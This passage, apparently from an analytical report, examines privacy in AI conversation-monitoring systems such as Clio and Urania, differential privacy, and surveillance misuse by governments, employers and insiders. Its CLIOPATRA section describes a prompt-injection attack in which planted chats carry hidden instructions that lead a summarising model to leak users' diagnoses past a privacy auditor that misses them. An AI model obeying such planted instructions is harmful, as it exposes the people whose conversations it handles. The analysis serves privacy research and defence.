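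## Whether aggregated findings still expose individuals

Anthropic has published some of the cluster descriptions that Clio produces for research. Users keep their privacy only if nobody can work out from these descriptions what any one of them wrote.

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether aggregated findings still expose individuals, using 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. A language model rated the privacy of the text at three stages on Clio's five-point scale, where 1 and 2 are failing scores.

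| Stage | Share rated 1 or 2 |
|---|---|
| Original conversations | about 10% |
| Descriptions of single conversations | about 1.5% |
| Cluster summaries | none |

Almost all the cluster summaries got a 5, and the rest got a 4. Anthropic also tested the auditor on 1,237 examples, about half of which contained invented private details such as names and addresses. The auditor classified 98% of the examples correctly.

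These are good results for ordinary conversations, but the test relied on the same kind of auditor that Clio uses as its last layer of protection. If the auditor overlooks some type of private detail, the detail gets through and the test does not count it. The test also did not include anyone trying to extract information.

### Summaries that quote conversations

The simplest way for a summary to expose someone is to quote them. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured this by planting invented email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations. A program then grouped the conversations into 54 clusters and summarised each by quoting examples from it.

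Only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings (2.8%) leaked into the summaries, so most of the imaginary users were safe. But the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings each exposed at least one user.

Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and deleted any text that looked like an identifier. Nothing leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The conversations in all 32 still contained planted strings, so the deletion probably prevented most of the leaks, although Mehta did not test the two defences separately. The planted strings were also easy to catch because the deletion patterns covered their format. The same patterns would miss a phrase such as "the only vet in the village".

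### How planted conversations can reveal a diagnosis

Clio avoids this problem by rewording conversations. However, *CLIOPATRA*, by Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), shows that rewording may not protect a user if an attacker can add conversations to the log. The attacker in the study knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, perhaps from social media or a friend, and wants to learn the disease the person mentioned to a chatbot.

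The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker submits many chats about someone with the same age, gender and symptom. Clio's descriptions of these chats resemble its description of the target's chat, so they may all end up in one cluster.
2. The planted chats carry hidden instructions that lead the summarising model to include medical history from the cluster.
3. The attacker searches the published summaries for the known details and reads off the disease.

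The attack also exploits Clio's minimum cluster size, a rule meant to protect individuals by grouping them with others. If Clio discards clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, the attacker plants 49. If the target's chat joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes it. If the target's chat is assigned to another cluster, the planted one is too small and Clio discards it. Publication therefore helps the attacker confirm that the target's chat is in the cluster, because the other 49 conversations are fake.

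Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's own system. They wrote 100 synthetic medical chats covering 47 possible diseases and mixed each one with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. They ran the copy with four families of models. If no summary revealed the disease, the attacker guessed it from the details already known. A language model guessing from those details alone was right for 22 of the 100 chats.

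| Models running Clio | Correct, text matching | Correct, with a language model reading the summaries | Targets for which a summary yielded an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 34 | 39 | 17 |
| Llama | 37 | 42 | 20 |
| Gemma | 37 | 44 | 19 |
| Qwen | 71 | 81 | 65 |

The last column matters most. On Claude, 17 of the 34 correct answers came from a summary, which leaves 17 lucky guesses. But an attacker who answered only when a summary named a disease was right all 17 times. Because such an attacker knows which answers to trust, the leak is more harmful than the modest success rate suggests.

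The paper's abstract reports success in "up to 65%" of cases, but its tables show rates as high as 81%. The 65% probably refers to the attacker who never guesses, tested against Qwen, where 64 of 65 answers were correct. Clio's instructions were written for Claude, so 17% is the better comparison for Anthropic's system.

The attack also worked in a second test outside medicine, where users asked for help building an app and included a secret key that gives access to an online service. The attacker, who knew the company's name and the type of app, recovered the key from 56 of 100 chats. The users had asked for the key to appear exactly as written, which probably made it more likely to remain after the first step.

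### Why the auditor missed the leaks

The researchers ran Clio's privacy auditor on 163 cluster summaries from which the attack had extracted a disease. The auditor flagged none of them and gave more than half of them the top rating. Its stated reasons were that the summaries contained no names or places and that many people share the same age and gender.

The auditor was following its instructions, which include an example that gives the top rating to a summary about a user's severe suicidal thoughts because nothing in it identifies the user. That rating is reasonable if the reader knows nothing about the people in the data, but a sister or an employer may need only an age and a symptom to recognize the user. An auditor that reads only the summary has no information about what its readers already know, and Anthropic's 98% accuracy figure came from examples with an identifying detail in the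 text.

Human reviewers might miss the leaks as well. A disguised version of the attack made the summary look like a routine request. When the attacker knew five symptoms, this version revealed the disease for 25 of 100 targets on Claude, compared with 26 for the undisguised version.

### How the attack fares in a larger log

The attack gets much weaker as the number of conversations grows, because the target's chat could be placed in more clusters. These results are for Claude, with an attacker who knew five symptoms and never guessed.

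| Conversations analysed | Diseases revealed, out of 100 targets |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 2 |

Every answer was correct, even in the largest test. Two cases are too few to give a precise rate, but they show that a large log does not protect everyone. Someone who knows five symptoms could also make a good guess without Clio, and the researchers put the accuracy of such guesses at 53%.

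Anthropic's real studies are harder to attack because they use a random sample of traffic. If a study samples 1% of conversations, the attacker cannot control exactly how many planted chats get in, so the 49-copy attack becomes unreliable. The attacker could instead plant far more chats than needed. If 1,000 of them reach the sample, the cluster is always large enough, but the summarising model reads only 50 descriptions, so it has about a 5% chance of reading the target's.

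In the test with 100,000 conversations and 1,000 planted chats, nine of 100 targets joined the planted cluster, so the chance of exposure is at most 9% × 5%, or about 0.45%. The target's chat also has only a 1% chance of being in the sample, which lowers the figure to roughly 1 in 22,000, and the attacker would have to submit about 100,000 chats to achieve that. Clio also requires a minimum number of separate accounts, while the copy's size check, as the paper describes it, counts only conversations.

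### Anthropic's reply and the August 2026 audit

The researchers reported the attack to Anthropic before publishing it. According to *CLIOPATRA*, the company questioned whether the assumptions about the attacker were realistic but acknowledged the general risk. The company was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter access to Clio. The researchers doubt that filters will be enough, since no filter catches everything and an attacker can disguise the leak.

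In August 2026, Anthropic published an outside audit of the cluster data from its pilot with independent researchers. A privacy group at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify users from the clusters. The group identified nobody, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation because the link revealed nothing about an identifiable person or organisation. It still plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

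The auditors worked with finished clusters, so they could not have planted conversations in the data. Anthropic considered planted conversations separately and called such an attack possible but "so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the sampling period only after a study, so an outsider would not know when to plant chats or what question the researchers were asking. The planted chats would also have to be sampled, reach the minimum cluster size and pass automated and human review.

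Annamalai and colleagues respond that the pilot creates a new kind of attacker. An outside researcher, or someone the researcher talks to, may know the questions in advance and have a reason to target a particular person. They also point out that malicious users already send Claude huge numbers of automated requests, so volume alone is weak protection.

The audit is good evidence that someone who only reads the published clusters will struggle to identify anyone. Given the 1 in 22,000 estimate, the attack also looks impractical at full scale for an outsider trying to learn one person's diagnosis. But Anthropic's case depends on the attacker not knowing the study's design, and that protection weakens as more researchers join the program. An audit that let the testers plant conversations in a real run would settle more of the disagreement. Kairouz, who helped design the attack, works at Google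 and also helped design Urania, Google's alternative to Clio, but readers can check the experiment themselves.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Exact figures can expose people even without an attack on the summaries. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The company would suppress the high-frustration category because it is too small, but anyone could subtract the other two from 100% and learn that it contained exactly one conversation.

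Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to results. Let M be the program that produces a result, x and x′ two logs that are identical except that one has an extra record, and E any set of possible results. The program is differentially private if, whichever log has the extra record:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The number ε, called the privacy budget, limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The number δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails, and the example below sets it to zero.

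Suppose a provider wants to publish the number of conversations about a rare disease. The true count is 50 without Ana's conversation and 51 with it. Before publishing the count, the provider adds a random whole number, usually close to zero, drawn from a distribution that gives differential privacy with ε = 1.

| Published count | Probability without Ana's conversation | Probability with it |
|---|---|---|
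| 49 | 17% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 46% | 17% |
| 51 | 17% | 46% |
| 52 | 6.3% | 17% |

In each row, one probability is about 2.7 (e¹) times the other. If Ana's employer thought there was a 50% chance that she had asked about the disease, a published count of 51 would raise that estimate to 73%. The estimate could rise only to about 52% with ε = 0.1, but could reach 99% with ε = 5, so a system can be differentially private and still give little protection.

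The guarantee holds for every possible log, including one full of planted chats, so the table would be the same even if the employer had written the other 50 conversations. Clio's minimum cluster size does not provide this guarantee.

### Why privacy budgets add up

If the provider publishes a second noisy result about the same conversations, the employer can combine the two. The first can multiply the odds by at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂. Together they can multiply the odds by:

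e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

The budgets therefore add up. If the provider published the same count with fresh noise every day for 30 days, the total budget would be 30, and a reader could usually tell from the average of the published numbers whether the true count was 50 or 51.

Privacy budgets do not add up when each result uses a separate group of people, because one person's record then affects only one result. A program can therefore publish noisy figures for thousands of clusters with the privacy budget for one, as long as each conversation belongs to a single cluster.

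### How Urania writes summaries without reading conversations

Urania applies this to the whole process of grouping and summarising chats. Liu and colleagues tested it on LMSYS-Chat-1M with the following budgets.

| Stage | What limits the effect of one conversation | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Build a list of about 200 keywords | Noise keeps rare words off the list | 1 |
| Find the cluster centres | Noise in the calculation | 2 to 10 |
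| Count each cluster | Noise, then a minimum size | 1 |
| Count the keywords in each cluster | At most five per conversation, plus noise | 1 to 5 |
| Write the summaries | The model sees only the top keywords | 0 |

The last stage adds no privacy loss because it uses only results that are already private. The model at this stage never sees a conversation, so it cannot quote one or follow an instruction hidden in it. Another model reads the conversations to pick keywords, but a planted instruction could at most change the five keywords for its own chat, and a passport number cannot appear unless it is on the keyword list. Urania also gives random keywords to empty clusters that pass the size check by chance, so a cluster's existence does not prove that it contains any conversations.

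The limit of five keywords also determines how much noise the program must add. At the strictest setting, it typically adds or subtracts about five from each keyword count. This hardly affects a word that appears in 100 conversations, but it can hide a word that appears in three.

### The loss of detail

Liu and colleagues compared Urania's topics with those from a simplified copy of Clio on the same data. The totals below are the sum of the privacy budgets for all the stages, including the keyword list.

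| Their name for the setting | Total ε | Share of topics kept |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | no limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

At the strictest setting, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Noise moved many cluster centres so far from the real conversations that their clusters were empty. The study could not show which topics disappeared, but small and unusual ones seem most at risk, and misuse investigators are often looking for these.

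Even this setting protects less than its name suggests. With ε = 5, a result can make an attacker's estimate of the odds that a particular conversation is in the log 148 times higher. This is a worst case, and an actual attacker would probably learn much less.

A language model judge chose Urania's summaries over the Clio copy's 62% to 70% of the time, perhaps because Urania's were shorter and more focused. But when the judge scored each summary separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so the comparison is weak evidence that either was useful.

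A larger log reduces the problem, because the noise does not grow with the number of conversations. Tucker-Ray and colleagues used a total ε of at most 0.04 for their statistics on 2.1 million image conversations with Gemini. If they had used all of it on a single count, the noise would typically have been about 25. That much noise would barely affect a count of 50,000 but would hide a group of 20. They also asked fixed yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user wanted to remove people from a picture, and the answers are easier to count privately than open-ended topics.

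*CLIOPATRA* includes an attack on a version of Urania set up to favour the attacker, with the list of diseases as its keywords. At ε = 25, the attacker was right 48% of the time on Claude, compared with 100% against Clio. Noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the summary, so the attacker could no longer trust the answer. At ε = 50, accuracy rose to 65% on Claude and 100% on Qwen. Both privacy budgets are far too large for a meaningful guarantee, but even the weaker setting did better than Clio's auditor, which stopped none of the leaks.

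Differential privacy protects only what a system releases, and the provider still holds every conversation. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a way to limit the provider's access to the conversations. A language model summarises the data inside sealed hardware on a server, and only noisy totals leave that hardware. This would suit assistants that run on a user's phone, where the small local model may be too weak to do the analysis.

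### Users with many conversations

Urania's guarantee covers one conversation, but most people have more than one. If Ana had 200 conversations in the log, removing all of them could change the odds by a factor of as much as e^(200ε). Even with an ε of 0.04, that is a factor of e^8, or nearly 3,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest for people who confide in a chatbot every day, who also have the most to lose.

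Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, proposes a system that protects all of a user's records together. It starts with a list of concepts that someone has chosen without looking at the private data. Each record gets a total weight of at most 1, divided among a few concepts. The system adds up each user's weights, z, and shrinks them if their sum, ‖z‖, exceeds a limit B:

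clipped weights = B × z / max(B, ‖z‖)

Suppose B is 1, and Ana has 150 conversations about insomnia and 50 about divorce. Her clipped weights are 0.75 and 0.25. She has no more influence on the result than someone with one conversation, so the same amount of noise can hide all 200 of hers. The system then sums the users' weights for each concept, adds noise and releases the concepts with the largest totals. A language model writes a report from only these released results, and a separate program can reject claims that the released figures do not support.

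Razeghi tested this form of protection on Amazon and Yelp reviews. When the system added noise to every concept and kept the top ten, they carried almost as much weight as the true top ten. This is encouraging, but reviews of beauty products and restaurants are much less varied than chats, and a list chosen in advance cannot reveal a new kind of misuse. In a separate test that protected single records, Razeghi added a rare topic to the list and planted records about it. The topic seldom appeared in the released results until many records had been planted.

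The guarantee also depends on knowing which records belong to the same person. Someone with three accounts would count as three users and could have up to three times the influence.

### Why formal privacy does not suit enforcement

The property that protects Ana also protects a criminal. Suppose a differentially private system publishes a list of offenders. Let r be the probability that it names a particular person when their records are in the log, and f the probability that it names them when those records are absent. The definition requires r ≤ e^ε × f + δ, so:

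f ≥ (r − δ) / e^ε

The table shows the consequence if the system is to name an offender 90% of the time, with δ close to zero.

| ε | Lowest possible chance of naming the same person without the evidence |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 86% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.6% |
| 9.1 | 0.01% |

With strong privacy, the list would be almost as likely to name a person if their incriminating records did not exist. To bring the error down to 0.01%, the provider would need an ε of about 9, which would let a result multiply the odds that something is true of a person by 9,000. Better clustering or a more capable model cannot get around this limit, because it follows from the definition of differential privacy.

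A system that protects single conversations could still expose an account with thousands of them, since its guarantee weakens with each one. An innocent person who uses the chatbot heavily would lose protection in the same way as someone misusing it. Razeghi's method prevents this, but it also hides how often an account makes a request, which investigators need to know. With B set to 1, a spammer who asked for keywords 10,000 times would count the same as a bakery owner who asked once.

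Formal privacy therefore suits research and trend detection. If requests for fake invoices rose from 4,000 to 9,000 in a month, noise of 25 would not hide the increase, and the provider could warn banks or train a classifier to detect such requests. Identifying the people who made the requests would still require a search that the privacy guarantee does not cover.

Clio's two versions reflect the same conflict between privacy and detecting misuse, even though neither has a formal privacy guarantee. Raising the minimum cluster sizes after the 2026 audit should make the research data safer, but it will also hide more small fraud rings from anyone who sees only that data. Safety runs have no minimum cluster size, so the change would not affect them.

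## How monitoring itself can be misused

Anthropic's safety staff can trace a Clio cluster to the accounts in it, which lets them ban spammers. The same steps can identify people who have done nothing wrong if someone uses them to look for something other than misuse.

The invented table below starts from the roof-repair example. The question changes from row to row and the method stays the same.

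| Question about each conversation | Resulting cluster | What the account records add |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user want text that attracts search traffic? | Generate search keywords about roof repair | Three accounts that share a payment card |
| Does the user criticise the government? | Write leaflets for Saturday's march | 40 names and email addresses |
| Does the user complain about working conditions? | Draft a letter inviting colleagues to join a union | Nine accounts on one warehouse's network |
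| Does the user mention medication? | Ask about the side effects of HIV drugs | The names on 200 payment cards |

The grouping program only measures how close the descriptions are in meaning, so it works as well on marchers as on spammers. Finding the marchers is probably easier. A fraud investigator can't identify spammers by topic alone, because the bakery owner asked for the same kind of help. But a government that objects to the march may want everyone who discussed it, so the topic is enough. In a cluster of 1,000 accounts with Clio's 3% error rate, about 970 would belong to people the government was looking for, and it may be willing to question the other 30 by mistake.

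Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic selected conversations related to American politics and checked them for banned campaigning. The purpose was legitimate, but the same process would probably also have worked for identifying which party each user supported.

### Which parts carry the risk

Most of the danger comes from the free choice of question, the links to accounts, location data and long histories.

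If staff could ask only questions from a fixed list, such as whether a conversation involves malware, they couldn't search for union organisers without first changing the list. But they would also lose Clio's main advantage, which is finding harms nobody had foreseen.

If the data were not linked to accounts, a government could learn that people were planning a march but not who they were. It could still act against the whole group, for example by closing the square where they planned to gather. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this risk of "group privacy violations", in which aggregated data exposes something sensitive about a community without identifying any member.

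Location data can narrow a large group to a few people whom someone has the power to punish. An employer has little use for a list of a thousand accounts across a country that discuss unions, but it could use a list of nine such accounts on its own warehouse network to target workers. Providers can't easily do without IP addresses, which can reveal location, because they also use them to link fraudsters' accounts.

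Keeping chat logs for a long time exposes users to rules that did not exist when they wrote. If a state bans abortion pills in June, a provider that keeps conversations for a year could identify people who asked about them legally in March. Deleting everything after 30 days would prevent this, because the March conversations would be gone before the ban.

### Governments

China already requires AI providers to report users they discover using their services for illegal activities. According to a translation on CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, Article 14 of the country's 2023 interim rules on generative AI requires the provider to take action such as issuing a warning or closing the account, keep the records and report the case to the authorities.

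The EU and the United States have reporting duties too, but for narrower categories such as threats to life and child sexual abuse material. Article 14 of China's rules covers any illegal activity, and China prosecutes some peaceful political speech as a crime. The rules alone don't show how often providers report such speech.

Newer Chinese rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, which took effect in July 2026, include a user identification requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services*. If providers have to verify legal names, they will no longer need payment cards or IP addresses to identify who wrote a message.

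Canada has considered a narrower duty since the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The Logic, a Canadian news site, reported that the government might require AI companies to report suspected imminent violence. In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), Emily Laidlaw, a cybersecurity law professor, called reporting every suspicion "just not workable".

In June 2026, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act responsibly (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). The bill includes crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence (Global News, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*). The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global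 revenue would push companies to monitor more conversations and disclose more of them to the police. This argument comes from opponents of the bill, but the incentive is plausible because the company would pay the fine, while the user would suffer from a mistaken report. Much depends on details that the government still had to work out. In late September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety*).

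Police can also try to use a provider's search tools through the courts. They normally ask for a named suspect's records, but with a "reverse" warrant they ask the provider to identify everyone who did a certain thing. US police have already used such warrants to ask who was near a certain place or who typed a certain phrase into a search engine. Christakis (2026) warns in Part 2 of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that the next step is a warrant to identify everyone who entered a given prompt.

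Language models would make these warrants more powerful. A model can find conversations about a subject in any language, even if they contain none of the keywords police would have thought to search for. It would also make mistakes. If police asked who had discussed making a petrol bomb, and the provider ran a classifier with a 0.01% false positive rate over 300 million stored conversations, the police would receive about 30,000 wrongly flagged conversations along with the correct matches.

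### Employers

An employer doesn't need a warrant to read conversations in a workspace it controls. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that business versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's products can give administrators access to staff chats and files, depending on the service and account. This access has legitimate uses, such as checking whether someone has pasted customer records into a chatbot.

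The same access would let an employer look for union organisers or for people who are ill, pregnant or about to resign. Until recently, staff had some protection because reading their conversations took so long. If 400 employees each have ten conversations a day over 250 working days a year, one person would need nearly 16,700 hours to read the resulting million conversations at a minute each. A model could describe and group them all for about $490, at the price Anthropic estimated for Clio in 2024.

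Clio's minimum cluster sizes would not protect these employees, because an employer can run any model on exported logs. The law may protect them better. US labour law, for instance, bars most private employers from spying on union activity. But employees can't complain about a search they don't know about. The Post's report shows what administrators can see, but not how often they use that access to target staff.

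### People who build surveillance tools

Some ChatGPT users have tried to build their own monitoring systems. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes accounts the company banned because their users appeared to have links to Chinese government entities. One user wanted promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe" that would supposedly scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. OpenAI had already reported a similar tool in February 2025, whose operators claimed it was for Chinese security forces.

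Another user wanted a proposal for a system to warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. The system would compare transport bookings with police records. The proposal did not define "high-risk", so officials could have applied the label to almost anyone. Providers use a similar method to catch fraudsters, joining separate records about one person.

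Other users tried to investigate individual critics. One asked ChatGPT who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked it who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not include the funding sources or the organisers' names.

These cases are good evidence that people want such tools, but weaker evidence that the tools exist. The users behind the two monitoring proposals asked ChatGPT for plans and sales material, and did not use it to carry out the monitoring. OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese government entity had used either system, and it describes the activity as consistent with individual users rather than large-scale official adoption. A more careful developer could run a model on a private computer and leave nothing in OpenAI's logs.

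OpenAI could ban these users only because it monitors its own service, including for political uses. That monitoring may have protected some of the people the users wanted to track, but it also required OpenAI to judge who was working for a government. A journalist who asks how a Uyghur tracking system works could look similar to these users in a log.

### Insiders and thieves

A stolen list of alerts can be more dangerous than the stolen conversations themselves, because the sensitive material has already been picked out. For example, a list of users flagged for suicidal messages would save a thief from having to search 300 million conversations to find them. The running record of users' mental health that Isak and Dressman suggest would be an especially tempting target. Many people on a stolen list of suspected criminals would be innocent, but they could still be blackmailed, since a blackmailer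 would have little reason to check whether the suspicion was correct.

Christakis lists open databases, leaks from sharing features, and stolen or exposed credentials among the known breaches of stored chats. The first part of the same study (Christakis, 2026) adds that users typically can't tell who may have access to their conversations, because companies disclose little about the vendors they share data with. Some of this sharing is for safety auditing, so checking a system can give more people access to users' chats.

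Insiders at other technology companies have spied on government critics. In 2022, a US jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia after he looked up critics' account details. An insider with access to chat logs could sell users' conversations, which can reveal much more than an email address and a phone number.

### Whether to publish how a detector works

Publishing a provider's monitoring methods helps other companies build similar defences and lets outsiders look for flaws, but it also helps spammers evade detection and gives would-be spies a design to copy.

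Tamkin and colleagues justify publishing Clio partly by arguing that its core technology was not new. Companies had used clustering for years, and others had recently built similar tools for different kinds of text. This argument is strong when applied to governments, because they usually lack the conversations rather than the method. It is weaker for an employer that has its staff's logs but no research team, because the paper includes instructions for the models and an estimate of the cost.

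They also argue that the public needs to know how people use and misuse AI, and that discussing such tools openly would encourage responsible use. The attack in *CLIOPATRA* supports openness, because outsiders found the privacy auditor's weakness by testing their own copy of Clio. If Anthropic had kept the design secret, someone might still have found the weakness, but users would have been less likely to hear about it.

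Anthropic's other reason was trust. It preferred telling users about Clio to building it secretly, even though publishing usage data could help competitors. Anthropic also mentions the safety version on a help page for users, but it has published far more about the less dangerous research version.

Publishing details of how monitoring works can also help people evade it. A spammer who has read the paper knows that similar requests from many accounts may end up in one cluster, and could vary the topics. In its pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic reduced this risk by withholding cluster descriptions that explained how users had got around its safeguards. A sensible rule would be to publish the general design and the error rates while withholding thresholds and current evasion tricks. The number of innocent people whose chats staff have opened should also be published, since critics would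 learn a lot from it and it would help spammers very little.

### Barriers and promises

Some safeguards make an abuse technically difficult, while others depend on a company or government keeping its word.

| Safeguard | What it is | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on purpose | A promise, sometimes backed by law | The provider or a legislature |
| Access controls | A barrier for most staff | Managers who grant access |
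| Access logs | A record made after access | Managers who ignore the log |
| No analysis by geography | A promise, if the provider keeps IP addresses | The provider |
| Independent audit | A promise | A provider that stops inviting auditors |
| Transparency reports | A promise, unless law requires them | The provider, or a government that orders secrecy |
| Separation of research from enforcement | Mostly a promise | The provider |
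| Deletion | A barrier | Nobody, once every copy is gone |
| Sealed hardware | A barrier | The provider, for future conversations |

**Purpose.** In Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers, its legal and privacy teams reviewed each study's questions, and the company first ran them on WildChat. These steps would have made it hard to hide a request to find union members. Anthropic's help page on the safety version describes limits on who can see the results but none on what staff may ask.

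Letting only a few people see monitoring results protects users from curious employees, but not from those few people or from an executive who orders a search. A tamper-proof log of searches deters abuse only if someone independent reads it.

A company can quickly change the limits it sets on its own monitoring. In December 2024, Tamkin and colleagues listed among Clio's protections that it "does not support analysis based on geography". Nine months later, Anthropic published figures on how people used Claude in different countries and US states. Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025) reports that the company used Clio to study about a million conversations and inferred locations from IP addresses. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) set minimums of 15 conversations and five accounts, and Anthropic (2026) released country and regional breakdowns again.

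The purpose was harmless. Economists learned, for example, that people in Hawaii often ask about tourism. But Anthropic already had the IP addresses, so it could reverse the limit without collecting anything new, and someone with worse motives could do the same.

Auditors from Imperial College London tested data that Anthropic had prepared for outside researchers. Anthropic's threat model for such releases excludes its internal use of the tool, its general handling of user data and the security of its systems. The audit therefore provides no evidence that the safety version is free of abuse. To check for abuse, auditors would need to read the questions staff asked and compare a sample of the accounts staff opened with their stated reasons for opening them.

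Transparency reports can reveal a sudden rise in government demands for users' data, but only after companies have handed the data over. Reports that cover only legal orders also omit voluntary disclosures. Christakis notes that the public knows almost nothing about how many conversations companies volunteer to the police or how often those referrals are mistaken.

The separation between research and enforcement has a gap. When a research run reveals violations of Anthropic's rules, the company passes the aggregated data to its safety team as standard practice (Anthropic, 2026). That data doesn't identify any accounts, but the safety team could turn a cluster's description into a question for the safety version, which does identify them. This is a reasonable way to catch criminals, but it would work equally well on any other group that a research run revealed.

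**Deletion and sealed hardware.** Deleting conversations prevents anyone from misusing them later, and processing them only in sealed hardware makes them hard to read. In May 2026, Meta launched a WhatsApp mode in which it can't read users' conversations with its AI assistant. Christakis calls this the first mass-market case of confidentiality enforced by design rather than by promise. Even if Meta withdrew the mode, it couldn't read conversations that the hardware had already processed and erased. But Meta also can't read those conversations to investigate fraud or a planned attack.

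### What civil liberties groups ask for

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF, a US digital rights group, wants police to obtain a warrant before they get anyone's chat logs. It says OpenAI explicitly accepts this requirement and that Anthropic "could stand to be more precise". It also asks companies to keep less data that police could demand, and to make three promises:

- to fight bulk orders for user data in court
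- to warn users before complying with a legal demand, so that they can challenge it
- to publish regular counts of legal demands, including bulk orders

EFF notes that Google complied with location-based reverse warrants for years before making mass location data technically difficult to hand over. That is a good reason to prefer technical barriers where they are possible. The three promises also cover only demands from outside the company. A company could keep all three and still search its own logs for critics, and an employer could still read staff chats. EFF separately calls for privacy laws that would minimise what companies collect, use, keep and disclose, which would address more of the problem.

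In Canada, the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms warns that proposals made after Tumbler Ridge could bring private AI conversations under state surveillance (JCCF, 2026). In the same report, it objects to Bill C-22, which it says would expand the state's access to personal data. The law professor Michael Geist makes a narrower objection in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (2026), where he argues against stretching an online safety law to cover chatbots.

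Anthropic consulted civil liberties experts while developing Clio, and they raised concerns about government access to data. Tamkin and colleagues report that the consultations led to broader language testing and clearer explanations of the privacy protections, but they do not report any new barrier to government access as a result.

### Whether people censor themselves

EFF argues that without privacy protections, people would hold back from using AI to learn, express themselves or seek help. Its examples include questions about abortion pills, protests and abusive relationships. The argument is plausible, but EFF gives no data.

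The closest figures on whether monitoring makes chatbot users censor themselves come from a poll by DuckDuckGo, a company that markets itself on privacy. According to Tech Times UK, 75% of respondents were unaware or unsure that law enforcement can subpoena chatbot conversations. One in three said they had told a chatbot secrets that they had kept from people they trusted. People who don't know about monitoring won't censor themselves because of it, so the effect may have been small so far. It could grow as arrests and court cases make monitoring better known.

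WildChat gives some evidence that monitoring does not always stop people from discussing sensitive subjects. Its users had agreed to let researchers publish their conversations, yet many wrote about drugs, sex and their families. They may have been unusually relaxed about privacy, or may not have read the agreement. The dataset also can't show what they decided not to type.

Research on other websites suggests that news of surveillance can change behaviour. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles had dropped suddenly after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government in June 2013. Chatbot users may react differently, because it may be harder to give up a source of advice they confide in than to skip an encyclopedia article.

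A provider could measure whether monitoring deters people from asking about sensitive topics by showing a random half of its users a clear notice about monitoring and comparing how often each half asked about health, politics or violence. If the notice reduced questions about abuse or suicide, the provider would know that its monitoring was driving away some of the people it might have helped.
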